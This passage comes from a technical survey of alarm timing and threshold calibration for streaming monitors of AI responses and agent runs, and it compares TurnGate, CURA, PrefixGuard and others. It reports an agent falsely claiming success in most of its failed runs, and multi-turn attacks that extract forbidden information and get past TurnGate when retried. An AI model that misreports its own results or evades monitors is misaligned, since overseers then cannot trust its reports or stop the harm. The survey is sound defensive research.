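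The paper compares the monitor only with letting every run finish. The obvious alternative is a fixed limit on the number of steps, which the paper mentions as common practice. Since the monitor can't stop a run before step 73, a limit at or near that step might save a similar number of tokens without any learned rules.

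## How do early-classification methods decide when to stop waiting?

Early classification of time series means assigning a sequence to a class before all of it has arrived. For example, a method might use a patient's blood pressure readings to classify the patient as needing surgery or not. A classifier estimates the probability of each class from the measurements so far, and a *trigger* decides whether to commit to a class now or wait for another measurement. The thresholds in the previous sections are triggers too, but most of them only limit errors, while early classification also penalizes delay.

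### What one more turn is worth

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, express both kinds of cost in the same unit, such as dollars. Committing at turn t costs

C_m(ŷ|y) + C_d(t),

where C_m is the cost of answering ŷ when the true class is y, and C_d is the cost of delay, which never falls as t grows. They credit this formulation to a 2015 paper by Dachraoui and colleagues. Anyone who knew the whole sequence could calculate the cost at every turn and pick the cheapest, but by then it would be too late to be early. The trigger has to compare the cost of committing now with a forecast of the cost later.

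Suppose a conversation has a 30% risk of harm. Calling a harmless conversation harmful costs $10, and calling a harmful one harmless costs $50. Calling this one harmful now costs 0.7 × $10 = $7 on average, and calling it harmless costs 0.3 × $50 = $15, so "harmful" is the better answer. Now suppose the next message will move the risk to either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. The better answer would be "harmless" at 10% and "harmful" at 50%, and either would cost $5 on average. Waiting therefore saves $2, so it is worthwhile if one turn of delay costs less than that.

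Waiting saves money here only because the next message can change the answer. If that message could move the risk only to 0.25 or 0.35, "harmful" would remain the better answer and the average cost would stay at $7. A trigger that requires a fixed confidence, such as 90% in one class, would wait in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the next turn might change the risk.

Looking only one turn ahead can also be a mistake. Suppose each turn of delay costs $1, the next message will be small talk, and the one after it will settle the matter. Waiting one turn raises the cost from $7 to $8, but waiting two lowers it to $2. Achenchabe and colleagues' rule therefore forecasts the cost of deciding at every remaining turn and decides now only if no later turn has a lower cost. Otherwise it waits one turn and repeats the calculation.

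To make these forecasts, they sort complete training sequences into groups. They estimate which groups a new prefix belongs to and look up how often the classifier errs in those groups at each later turn. Grouping by the classifier's confidence worked better than clustering similar sequences, the method used in 2015. All their versions beat a strong rule by Mori and colleagues that considers only the present, and in the experiments, much of the advantage came from looking ahead. But *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) points out that a wrong forecast of future costs can lead to a poor decision.

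Some older triggers need no explicit penalties. Achenchabe and colleagues describe TEASER, which commits to a class once a second classifier has accepted it several times in a row. They object that TEASER's settings still imply some penalty for delay, which the user does not choose.

### A monitor can commit to only one answer

An early classifier can label a sequence harmless at turn 3 and move on to the next. A safety monitor can stop early only to raise an alarm, as in Wald's test without the lower limit, so it has to read every harmless episode to the end unless it raises a false alarm. Early classifiers save much of their time by deciding easy cases in either class quickly, so similar savings are not to be expected from a monitor for rare harm.

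Delay also affects a safety monitor differently. The delay term C_d(t) is the same for both classes, but a monitor loses almost nothing by waiting in a harmless conversation, and in a harmful one it loses little until the damage is near. The expected loss from waiting one more turn is roughly the probability that this turn does the damage, multiplied by the size of the damage. If the monitor can check each reply before releasing it, it loses little by waiting until the harmful reply appears.

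The look-ahead rule also assumes a known final turn, at which the classifier must answer. This assumption fits fixed-length sensor recordings better than conversations.

### Keeping early answers nearly as accurate as late ones

A developer can limit the accuracy lost by stopping early instead of penalizing delay. In *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024) define the *accuracy gap* as the share of sequences that the classifier gets right when it sees the whole sequence but wrong when it stops early. Here α limits this gap instead of false alarms. They set α = 10% and δ = 1%, so the gap may exceed 10% for at most 1% of calibration sets.

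Their simple version stops as soon as the classifier's confidence in its answer reaches a threshold. They choose the threshold by fixed-sequence testing with the binomial p-value described earlier, counting gap errors instead of false alarms.

This guarantee is *marginal*, meaning it covers only the average over all stopping times. For example, if 20% of sequences stop at turn 1 and 45% of those answers are gap errors, while later answers have none, the overall gap is 9%. That is within the limit, even though almost half of the answers at turn 1 are wrong.

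The *conditional* version limits the gap among all sequences that have stopped by turn t, for every t at once. It uses a separate threshold for each turn. With ten turns and thresholds in steps of 0.01, there are about 10²⁰ combinations, too many to test. Ringel and colleagues therefore split the calibration set and proceed in two stages:

1. On the first part, they choose thresholds one turn at a time. Turn 1 gets the lowest threshold that keeps the observed gap among the sequences stopping there within α. Turn 2 gets the lowest one that keeps the gap within α among all sequences stopped by then, and so on. If no threshold works, the classifier can't stop at that turn.
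2. On the second part, they test these thresholds from the end backwards. They begin with a rule that can stop only at the last turn, then allow the last two turns, and so on. A rule passes only if the gap passes the binomial test at every turn from its first permitted stop onwards. They keep the last rule before the first failure.

Testing backwards leaves the earliest stops, which have the least data, until last. With α = 10% and δ = 1%, at least 44 calibration sequences must have stopped by a given turn for that turn to pass, even if none is a gap error.

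On five standard data sets, the two versions gave these results:

| Data set | Gap among the earliest 20%, marginal | Gap among the earliest 20%, conditional | Share of sequence read, marginal | Share of sequence read, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 17.1% | 5.7% | 58% | 45% |
| ElectricDevices | 11.7% | 3.0% | 47% | 55% |
| PenDigits | 8.6% | 4.9% | 45% | 57% |
| Tiselac | 8.1% | 6.4% | 21% | 22% |
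| WalkingSittingStanding | 0.4% | 3.3% | 13% | 6% |

The marginal version let the gap among the earliest answers exceed 10% on two of the five data sets. The conditional version kept it well below 10% on all five and was faster than the marginal version on two, probably because it can use a different threshold at each turn. However, when a language model answered multiple-choice questions about long texts, the conditional version read 83% of the text on average and the marginal version 48%, so protecting the early answers removed most of the benefit of stopping early.

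Neither version is suitable for rare harm as it stands, because the accuracy gap treats misses and false alarms alike. If 1% of conversations are harmful, a rule that calls every conversation harmless after turn 1 has a gap of at most 1%. Measuring the gap only among harmful conversations would prevent this, but calibration would then require many of those conversations. *Optimizing Detection Time and Specificity* comes closer to what a monitor needs, because it requires a minimum detection rate and then trades speed against false alarms.

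### Measures that penalise late alarms

Researchers who look for signs of depression in people's online posts have developed measures that combine errors and delay. David Losada and Fabio Crestani proposed the *early risk detection error*, or ERDE, in 2016. It averages these costs over all episodes:

| Result | Cost |
|---|---|
| Harmless, no alarm | 0 |
| Harmless, alarm | usually the base rate π |
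| Harmful, no alarm | 1 |
| Harmful, alarm after k turns | 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k−o)) |

The penalty for a correct alarm reaches one half at turn o and soon afterwards nearly equals the penalty for a miss. Common choices for o are 5 and 50, which give ERDE₅ and ERDE₅₀.

*Latency-weighted F1*, which Sadeque, Xu and Bethard proposed in 2018, multiplies F1 by a speed factor. A correct alarm after k turns has the penalty

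−1 + 2/(1 + e^(−p(k−1))),

which is 0 at turn 1 and approaches 1 for very late alarms. The constant p makes the penalty 0.5 at the median episode length, and the speed factor is 1 minus the median penalty over all correct alarms.

The table shows both measures for the invented test set of 1,000 episodes from the first section. The monitor catches 80 of the 100 harmful episodes and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones. In this example, every correct alarm comes at turn 7 and the median episode has ten turns.

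| Monitor | ERDE₅ (lower is better) | ERDE₅₀ (lower is better) | Latency-weighted F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms at turn 7 | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.46 |
| Flags every episode at turn 1 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| Never raises an alarm | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

ERDE₅ gives a better score to flagging everyone at the first turn than to a monitor that works well. It counts turns from the start of the episode, so it penalises an alarm at turn 7 of the phishing conversation even though the harm only begins at turn 8. Latency-weighted F1 ranks the three sensibly, but it uses a median, so the slowest alarms could come much later without changing the result.

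### Learning from episode labels alone

Early-classification methods for language models differ mainly in what their labels mark. The simplest use one label per episode. Earlier systems for detecting online grooming cut long chats into segments and gave each segment the label of the whole chat. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) attributes false alarms in these systems to the copied labels.

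*ParetoMIL* uses multiple-instance learning, so its model gets one label for each dialogue and has to learn which turns explain it. The scorer combines the turns so that the risk can never fall. A trigger trained by reinforcement learning decides when to raise an alarm, and a control parameter sets the balance between speed and accuracy without retraining. The risk can still work as a score with a calibrated threshold, but a value that can rise and never fall can't be the correct probability of harm by the end of the dialogue, because correct probabilities have no predictable drift.

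*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar design on five sets of dialogues and agent runs. Failure here means an unresolved support case, a missed donation or an unfinished task, not harm. The researchers first asked three language models to rate, with hindsight, how relevant each turn of the failed episodes was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the episode.

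The monitor combines two estimates. One comes from a model trained on copied labels, which reacts early but is less accurate. The other comes from a model that assigns each turn a risk and a weight, and is trained so that the weighted sum over a full episode predicts the episode's label. It then keeps the highest contributions so far. With a simple threshold, the combined estimate's maximum accuracy was 2 to 12 percentage points higher than that of copied labels alone on all five data sets.

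The trigger, α-STOP, learns to maximise

a · (accuracy) − (1−a) · (delay),

where the user sets the weight a between 0 and 1 when running the monitor. (The original calls this weight α.) The table compares triggers by hypervolume, an area that grows as a method offers better combinations of accuracy and speed. ALERT\* and FIRMBOUND are earlier learned triggers, and all four use the same merged estimate.

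| Trigger | Customer support | Appointment booking | Donation requests | App tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-STOP | 0.734 | 0.584 | 0.757 | 0.744 | 0.896 |
| Single threshold | 0.694 | 0.511 | 0.675 | 0.712 | 0.887 |
| FIRMBOUND | 0.669 | 0.410 | 0.609 | 0.701 | 0.869 |
| ALERT\* | 0.681 | 0.361 | 0.585 | 0.680 | 0.859 |

A single tuned threshold beat both earlier triggers on every data set, and it had been competitive with E-valuator. α-STOP did better still, but it also uses a numerical summary of the text and both original estimates. When Baidya and colleagues gave it only the merged estimate and the time, its hypervolume on appointment booking fell to 0.408, below the single threshold's 0.511. On that data set, at least, its advantage came from the additional information, not from a better rule for when to stop.

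The weight a does not set a limit on false alarms, and the accuracy score that Baidya and colleagues use counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. To keep false alarms within 5%, a developer would still have to try different values of a on held-out harmless episodes. The monitor's practical advantage is that each decision costs about a thousandth of a cent, compared with one to three cents for asking GPT-5.2.

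Rewarding early warnings during training can distort the probabilities. *TRACER* (2026), a monitor for failing task-oriented dialogues, adds a reward whenever the forecast for a failed dialogue exceeds 0.5, and the reward is larger when more of the dialogue remains. If the true risk is 0.45, a forecast of 0.51 does only slightly worse under the log score but can earn the reward, so forecasting the true risk no longer gives the best expected result.

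### Labelling individual tokens

Schirmer and colleagues found almost perfect detection on FineHarm, a data set in which every token is labelled. *From Judgment to Interference* describes how researchers built it from responses in an existing safety data set and new ones generated by a Llama model that lacks safety training. Three moderation services voted on whether each new response was harmful. A language model then judged every sentence, and the researchers dropped responses whose sentence labels contradicted the overall label. About 29,000 responses remained, 44% of them harmful.

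Finally, they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful and all other words as harmless. If a harmful sentence in a phishing guide mentions a bank, the word "bank" counts as harmful. The labels show roughly where the harmful sentences are, but not which words make them harmful. Such a regular rule may also be easier to learn than human judgements.

The Streaming Content Monitor trains on both token and response labels. An additional loss keeps the two kinds of prediction consistent:

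−log(1 − r + r·m),

where r is the predicted probability that the full response is harmful and m is the highest score of any token. The loss is large if the monitor calls a response harmful but finds no harmful token in it.

In use, the monitor halts a response once k tokens have crossed the threshold. The researchers chose k between 1 and 10 for the best F1 on validation data. A response raises an alarm exactly when its k-th highest token score reaches λ, so the calibration rules for the maximum would also work for that score. The table compares the largest version with an ordinary classifier of the same size:

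| Monitor (7 billion parameters) | Episode false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on finished responses | 6.7% | 92.3% |
| Same classifier on every prefix | 36.8% | 98.4% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 2.3% | 97.2% |

Applying the ordinary classifier to every prefix increased its false alarms more than fivefold, even though its k was tuned too. The comparison with finished responses is less informative, because the 7B classifier did worse than the 1.5B version. If only 1% of responses were harmful, about 30% of the Streaming Content Monitor's alarms would be correct.

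The monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful response on average, but the harm may already have begun by then. Harmful words occur about equally often in all parts of FineHarm's harmful responses, so a monitor that only recognises harm under way could also stop most of them early.

### Labelling the turn that matters

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to catch harm that builds up over several innocent-looking turns. It labels the first turn at which the conversation as a whole contains enough information for a capable person to cause the harm. Its monitor, TurnGate, reads each reply before the user sees it. Reading the replies matters because the same questions may be safe with vague answers and dangerous with detailed ones.

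An automated attacker generated 8,000 harmful conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity by trying different routes to a forbidden goal. After each reply, an evaluator checked whether the information was sufficient, and the conversation ended when it was. Another 8,000 conversations use similar technical terms for harmless goals.

TurnGate is a model with 4 billion parameters. It first learns from the turn labels and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards blocking at exactly the labelled turn. Misses, false alarms and premature blocks all reduce the reward. The table compares it with other ways of training the same model:

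| Training | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at the exact turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation labels | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| Turn labels, equal weights | 7.0% | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Turn labels, weighted by cost | 16.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Reinforcement learning clearly helped: it halved the misses of the weighted version TurnGate started from, with almost the same false-alarm rate. The evidence for turn labels is less clear. The model trained on conversation labels missed the fewest attacks but blocked far more harmless conversations, and Shen and colleagues don't compare it with the turn-label model at the same false-alarm rate. Their score counts an early block as a partial failure, although it prevents the harm just as well. A baseline that always blocks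 at a fixed turn would show how much of the exact timing comes from the typical length of the attacks.

TurnGate is also far from secure against an attacker that can retry. An attacker that could change its approach after each block succeeded in 26% of cases when allowed the fewest attempts, and in nearly 68% when allowed five times as many.

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) labels the *decisive error* in agent runs, the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. These labels again concern failed tasks, not harm. Some were made by inserting a mistake into a successful run and letting the agents continue from there. For runs that failed naturally, language models proposed which step was the decisive error and other models checked the proposal.

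The monitor, AgentForesight-7B, first trains on pairs of prefixes, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it. The correct verdict is "continue" for the shorter prefix and "alarm" for the longer one. A second training stage rewards the monitor for identifying the right step, with partial credit for nearby steps.

On held-out runs, the trained model located the exact step of the decisive error in 59.5% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest general model Zhang and colleagues prompted for the same task, located 54.0% but raised false alarms in 43.2%. Training therefore improved the false-alarm rate much more than the detection of the exact step. The 2.4% rate is probably optimistic for ordinary use, because they excluded successful runs with invalid tool calls or steps that strayed from the goal, and real agents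 often make such mistakes and recover.

Neither TurnGate nor AgentForesight-7B has an adjustable threshold in these tests, because each outputs a verdict instead of a score. Their false-alarm rates depend on the training rewards and the choice of final model. TurnGate wrongly blocked 2.6% of harmless conversations when trained and tested only on chemistry, 7.1% when trained and tested only on cybersecurity, and 16.6% when trained on both. A developer who needs a fixed limit on false alarms could use the probability of the "block" or "alarm" verdict as the score, as Schirmer and colleagues do with Llama Guard, and calibrate λ as usual.

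## How much warning do alarms give, and what does earlier warning cost?

Whether an alarm is early depends on whether we measure from the start of the episode, its end or the onset of harm. In the phishing conversation, the alarm at turn 7 comes one turn before the harm. If the model had written the email at turn 4 instead, the alarm would come three turns after the harm, even though its distance from the start and end of the conversation would be the same.

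An alarm halfway through a response can still come after the harm has begun. Suppose the harmful part of a 400-token response begins at token 100. An alarm at token 200 blocks the second half of the response, but the user has already seen 100 harmful tokens. Judging whether an alarm could have prevented the harm requires measuring its distance from the onset of the harm, which most data sets don't mark.

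De Negri and colleagues point out that even papers that mark the first bad sentence treat the same alarm differently. If an alarm comes a few words before that sentence, Kavumba and colleagues count it as timely, just like an alarm inside the sentence. The Qwen3Guard guardrail paper reports such early alarms separately and gives no credit for them. Itkin, who studies hallucinations, counts them as misses.

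De Negri and colleagues also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis in hospital patients. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had begun to test for or treat sepsis, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model's predictions may partly have reflected what the clinicians already suspected.

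### Equal ranking, unequal warning

PREWARN, an evaluation protocol by De Negri and colleagues, scores a monitor separately on judging finished responses, detecting failures, and warning of failures before they begin. It fixes the alarm threshold in advance to meet a chosen false-alarm budget.

The test concerns repetitive loops, not harm. Three open-weight models (Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) answered 3,630 prompts ten times each, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A response fails if it enters a loop that lasts until the limit, which happened in 3% to 9% of the main test responses. A judge model marked the onset of each loop, defined as the first token of the first pass through it, before anything has visibly repeated. Human reviewers checked the judge's verdicts and onsets in the test data.

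AUROC was nearly useless for choosing a monitor. One rule gave a score of 1 to the 4,096th token and 0 to every other token. Its AUROC was about 0.999 on all three models, because every loop reaches the 4,096-token limit and few healthy responses do. But its alarm came a median of 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop began.

The AUROC depends only on the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurs. De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this by rearranging the scores of a probe with an AUROC of 0.9998 in two ways that left the AUROC unchanged. When they kept only the highest score in each response, 1% of first alarms came before the loop, compared with 96% when they shuffled the scores within each response.

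They also ranked 27 probes for Apertus by AUROC on validation data. This order agreed only weakly with the order by *warning coverage*, the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that a probe flags (rank correlation 0.33, where 1 means the same order). Ranking the probes by warning coverage on validation data predicted their order on test data much better, with a correlation of 0.94.

The next table compares a probe with random alarms and a repetition counter at a 5% budget. Random alarms have the same small chance of going off at every token. The repetition counter measures how much of the recent text repeats earlier text. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

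| Model and monitor | Detection rate | Alarm before the loop, among detected | Alarm before the loop, among all loops | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, random alarms | 32% | 25% | 8% | 985 tokens late |
| Apertus, repetition counter | 93% | 30% | 28% | 148 late |
| Apertus, probe | 100% | 66% | 66% | 172 early |
| Llama, random alarms | 29% | 34% | 10% | 632 late |
| Llama, repetition counter | 99% | 36% | 35% | 231 late |
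| Llama, probe | 100% | 59% | 59% | 137 early |
| Mistral, random alarms | 35% | 17% | 6% | 1,254 late |
| Mistral, repetition counter | 100% | 20% | 20% | 192 late |
| Mistral, probe | 99% | 26% | 26% | 108 late |

Among all loops, the repetition counter warns about three and a half times as often as random alarms, because random alarms miss about two thirds of the loops. The probe does best, but on Mistral its lead over the counter is small. De Negri and colleagues conclude that no untrained baseline warns much more often than random alarms, which is true only among the responses that raised an alarm.

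The probes may succeed partly by tracking response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe that tracks length would get some warnings right. The probes give the least warning on Mistral, where the median loop begins around token 400, compared with about 800 on Apertus and 1,100 on Llama. A rule that raises an alarm at, say, token 700 would test this explanation. The paper's length rule can't, because it fires only at the limit.

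A second kind of probe is trained together with small adjustments to the model layers below it, which requires running those layers twice. With this probe, warning coverage more than doubled, but the share of first alarms before the loop rose by only 4 to 6 percentage points. Many of the additional flags came long before the loop, often in responses that already had an early alarm.

### What a stricter budget costs

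Lowering λ can move an episode's alarm forward or leave it in place, but never delay it. As the false-alarm budget grows, the monitor catches at least as many harmful episodes and catches each of them at least as early. How much it gains depends on the monitor. For the probes above, the gain in detection was very different from the gain in warning:

| False-alarm budget | Apertus: detected / warned before the loop | Llama: detected / warned | Mistral: detected / warned |
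|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% / 42% | 97% / 18% | 89% / 7% |
| 5% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 59% | 99% / 26% |
| 10% | 100% / 75% | 100% / 72% | 99% / 38% |

On Llama, tightening the budget from 5% to 1% barely changed detection but removed more than two thirds of the early warnings. The probe flags far more tokens inside a loop than before it, so a high threshold still detects the loop, but only after it starts. A high detection rate at a strict budget is therefore poor evidence that a monitor warns early.

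Requiring several flagged tokens in a row can ease this trade-off, but it also adds a delay. It filters out isolated high scores in healthy responses, so the threshold can be lower for the same budget. De Negri and colleagues tried runs of 16 and 64 tokens. With 64, the Mistral probe's warning coverage rose from 3% to 41%, but its median first alarm moved from 108 to 114 tokens after the onset. The lower threshold starts a run of flags sooner, but the alarm then has to wait for 63 more tokens. For the two adjusted probes on Mistral, this wait was longer than the time saved by starting sooner, and the alarm came about 30 tokens later.

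### Alarms for a computer-use agent

In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark, and failed 71 of them. These figures measure task failure rather than harm. The agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the 71 failed runs, so its own reports were of little help in detecting failures.

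The monitor uses only what the software around the agent can record. At each step it combines six signals, including the number of tokens written, how unexpected the new screen is, and how often the agent has recently used phrases such as "not working". It standardises the signals, adds them, and accumulates the result with CUSUM. Kumar and colleagues set the alarm threshold by applying *Learn then Test* to successful runs, with 95% confidence.

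Two simpler alarms were calibrated the same way. One applies CUSUM to the token count alone, and the other fires after a fixed number of steps.

| Budget α | CURA: realised false alarms | CURA: detection rate | CURA: median lead before the end | Token count: detection rate | Step count: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps | 34% | 34% |
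| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps | 38% | 47% |

These figures include runs that helped to set the thresholds. In repeated tests that used separate successful runs for fitting, calibration and testing, CURA's detection rates were 24%, 41% and 56%. At 5%, CURA is no better than counting tokens. At 10% and 20%, it catches more failures than either simple alarm, but there were only 71 failures, so the advantage at 10% is about six runs. On finished runs, the total token count had an AUROC of 0.80 and CURA's combined score had an AUROC of 0.83, but the difference was not statistically significant.

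The long warning times arise partly because the monitor mostly catches agents that struggle for a long time. At α = 5%, half of the detected runs had at least 42 steps left after the alarm, but the median failed run lasted only 23 steps. At α = 10%, the monitor detected 61% of failures on tasks that span several applications and none on media-player or document tasks, where failed runs tended to end quickly and without visible trouble. Nobody marked the decisive mistake in each run, so an alarm 31 steps before the end may have come after that mistake.

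### Why the median lead shrinks as the budget grows

CURA's median lead falls from 42 steps at the strictest threshold to 19 at the loosest, because each median covers only the failures caught at that threshold. The strictest threshold catches 20 of the 71 failures, and the loosest catches 43. Loosening the threshold can't delay an alarm, so the original 20 are still caught at least as early, but the 23 additional failures have much shorter leads and pull the median down.

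In a smaller invented example, a strict threshold catches three failures with leads of 40, 42 and 44 steps. A looser one catches the same three with leads of 45, 47 and 50 steps, and four more with leads of 5, 8, 10 and 12. The looser threshold gives more warning of every failure, but the median lead among caught failures falls from 42 steps to 12.

Counting missed failures as having zero lead removes this effect. The median over all 71 failures is then zero at α = 5% and 10%, because the monitor misses more than half of them, and it can be above zero only at 20%. Another solution is to report the share of all failures with a lead of at least, say, ten steps, since this share can never fall as the budget grows.

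The probes for repetitive loops showed the opposite pattern, with their median alarm moving steadily earlier as the budget grew. This happened because even the strictest threshold caught nearly all loops, so a larger budget added few late detections.

### What the alarms were worth

Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with the monitor switched on at α = 20%. When an alarm went off, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, could correct the agent or make it plan again, at most twice. Alarms went off in 38 of the reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded. Using Claude Opus 5 as the planner from the start also recovered 23 of the 70, so the monitored runs recovered as many tasks while using the stronger model in about half the reruns.

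But the same threshold also raised false alarms on 46 of the 290 successful runs. When Kumar and colleagues reran those 46 with the supervisor, eight failed. The net gain was therefore 15 tasks, which raised the success rate from 80.3% to 84.5%.

This gain is probably an overestimate. Agents behave differently from run to run, and Kumar and colleagues regard 13 of the 23 recoveries in each group as consistent with chance. All but one of the failed runs got a second attempt, which could succeed by luck, but the 244 successful runs without an alarm were not repeated, so none of them could turn into a failure. Calling in the supervisor at random moments would show how much the timing of the alarms contributed, but the experiment didn't test this.

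### High rankings and late alarms in PrefixGuard

Huang and colleagues tested their monitor, PrefixGuard, on four benchmarks of recorded agent runs and found a gap between how well it ranks prefixes by risk and how usable its alarms are. The outcome to predict is again a failed task. They measure ranking by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking has a score about equal to the share of prefixes that are risky. The table gives results for predicting failure within the next three steps, with a 10% false-alarm budget.

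| Benchmark | Risky prefixes | AUPRC | Detection rate | Realised false alarms | Average lead, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 30% | 0.84 | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 9% | 0.70 | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 9% | 0.59 | 74% | 9% | 6% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 7% | 0.56 | 96% | 10% | 22% |

WebArena has the highest AUPRC but the lowest detection rate and the shortest lead. Part of this contrast arises because AUPRC is higher when more prefixes are risky. AUPRC also pools all prefixes, including the last one of each failed run, where an alarm is too late to help. The alarm threshold instead depends on the highest score in each successful run, so one misleading step can raise it.

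Detection rates can also be misleading because they don't measure how early an alarm comes. A simple anomaly detector, which compares the mix of an agent's actions with the mix in successful runs, caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, with false alarm rates between 7% and 10%. It beat PrefixGuard on detection, but its average lead was only 4% to 8% of the run. On TerminalBench, where runs average 37 steps, the lead was about one and a half steps.

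Huang and colleagues average the lead over all failed runs and count a miss as zero, so their figures avoid the problem of the shrinking median. When they trained the monitor to predict eventual failure instead of failure within three steps, the average lead rose to between 40% and 62% of the run, and the monitor still detected 66% to 88% of failures. However, every test task also appears in the training data, so the monitor may have learned which tasks agents usually fail. An alarm on such a task can come very early without any sign that the run itself is going wrong. Comparing the monitor with each task's failure rate in training would show how much of the lead comes from recognizing such tasks.

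### How many alarms are true

Failures are common in all these tests, whereas serious harm in ordinary traffic may be very rare. With base rate π, detection rate d and episode false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are true is

πd / (πd + (1−π)f).

Suppose one episode in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. A million episodes then contain 100 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms, or about 0.8%, are true.

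Better detection barely raises the share of alarms that are true. Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful episodes, only 1% of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true at 80% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%. Guaranteeing such a low rate with 95% confidence takes at least 37,000 harmless calibration episodes, by the formula given earlier.

In the OSWorld test, CURA's threshold for α = 10% gives about 30 true alarms and 19 false ones, so about 61% are true. If only one run in 10,000 failed and the two error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 1,560 would be true.

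In the example with 80% detection, an alarm still raises the probability of harm to 80 times the base rate, which may justify a closer look but hardly justifies accusing the user.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms before a human reviews them. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones, 72 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so a human reviewer would find harm in 42% of them. These rates have to hold for episodes that have already triggered the first monitor. A crime novelist whose harmless request triggered the first monitor may well trigger the second check too.

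### Choosing a point on the curve

Moving to a looser threshold is worthwhile if the additional harm it prevents is worth more than the additional false alarms cost. Let Δd be the additional share of harmful episodes that get an alarm in time, and Δf the additional share of harmless episodes flagged. If a timely alarm prevents a loss of v and a false alarm costs c, the looser threshold pays off when

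v/c > (1−π)Δf / (πΔd).

The cost c includes the reviewer's time and the interruption for the user. The right-hand side is the number of additional false alarms for each additional warning. The table gives this number for the Llama probe, where 7.8% of responses loop, and for a hypothetical harm monitor with the same error rates, where one episode in 10,000 is harmful.

| Change of budget | Extra false alarms per 1,000 responses | Extra warnings per 1,000 responses | False alarms per warning | The same at 1 in 10,000 |
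|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 39 | 32 | 1.2 | about 1,000 |
| 5% to 10% | 39 | 10 | 3.9 | about 3,300 |

Both changes add the same number of false alarms, but the second brings less than a third as many warnings. If a false alarm costs $5, raising the harm monitor's false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% is worthwhile when a timely warning prevents more than about $5,000 of damage. Raising it further to 10% is worthwhile only when a timely warning prevents more than about $16,500. A team that can review only 100 alarms for every million episodes has to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.01%, whatever the possible damage.

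The value v depends on how quickly the damage happens. A repetitive loop wastes computation gradually. At the 1% budget, the median alarm on Llama comes 250 tokens into a loop that would otherwise run for about 3,000, so stopping it then avoids more than 90% of the waste. A warning before the onset would add very little, so the strict budget is probably the best choice. For a phishing email, an alarm one turn after the user has received the text prevents almost nothing, so only alarms before the onset should count towards Δd.

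The cost c depends on what happens after an alarm. Kumar and colleagues also calculated that stopping each run at its alarm, using a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate, would save 28% of the tokens but lower the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%, because every false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. With the supervisor, only eight of the 46 false alarms turned a success into a failure. A false alarm therefore loses a whole solved task if it stops the run, but only about a sixth of one on average, plus the supervisor's computation, if it calls the supervisor. The same monitor can thus use a looser threshold when alarms call the supervisor instead of ending the run.

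## When do calibrated thresholds stop holding?

A threshold calibrated to a 5% false alarm rate keeps that rate only while the calibration conditions hold. The guarantees in the earlier sections depend on five assumptions, each of which can fail in ordinary use.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| New harmless episodes resemble the calibration episodes | A developer calibrates on curated prompts, then releases the product to the public |
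| Calibration episodes are independent | Most of them come from a few heavy users |
| Episodes stay about as long as before | An update lets agents work for twice as many steps |
| The labels are right | A judge model calls violent fiction harmful |
| The scorer and the monitored model stay the same | A new model version replaces the one whose activations a probe reads |

The false-alarm rate doesn't change when only the base rate changes or when attackers learn to avoid alarms, because λ depends only on harmless episodes. But the attackers' new episodes no longer resemble the harmful ones in the test set, so the measured detection rate stops applying. Schirmer and colleagues note that a calibrated threshold is only as robust to such attacks as the scorer behind it.

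### Different traffic and longer episodes

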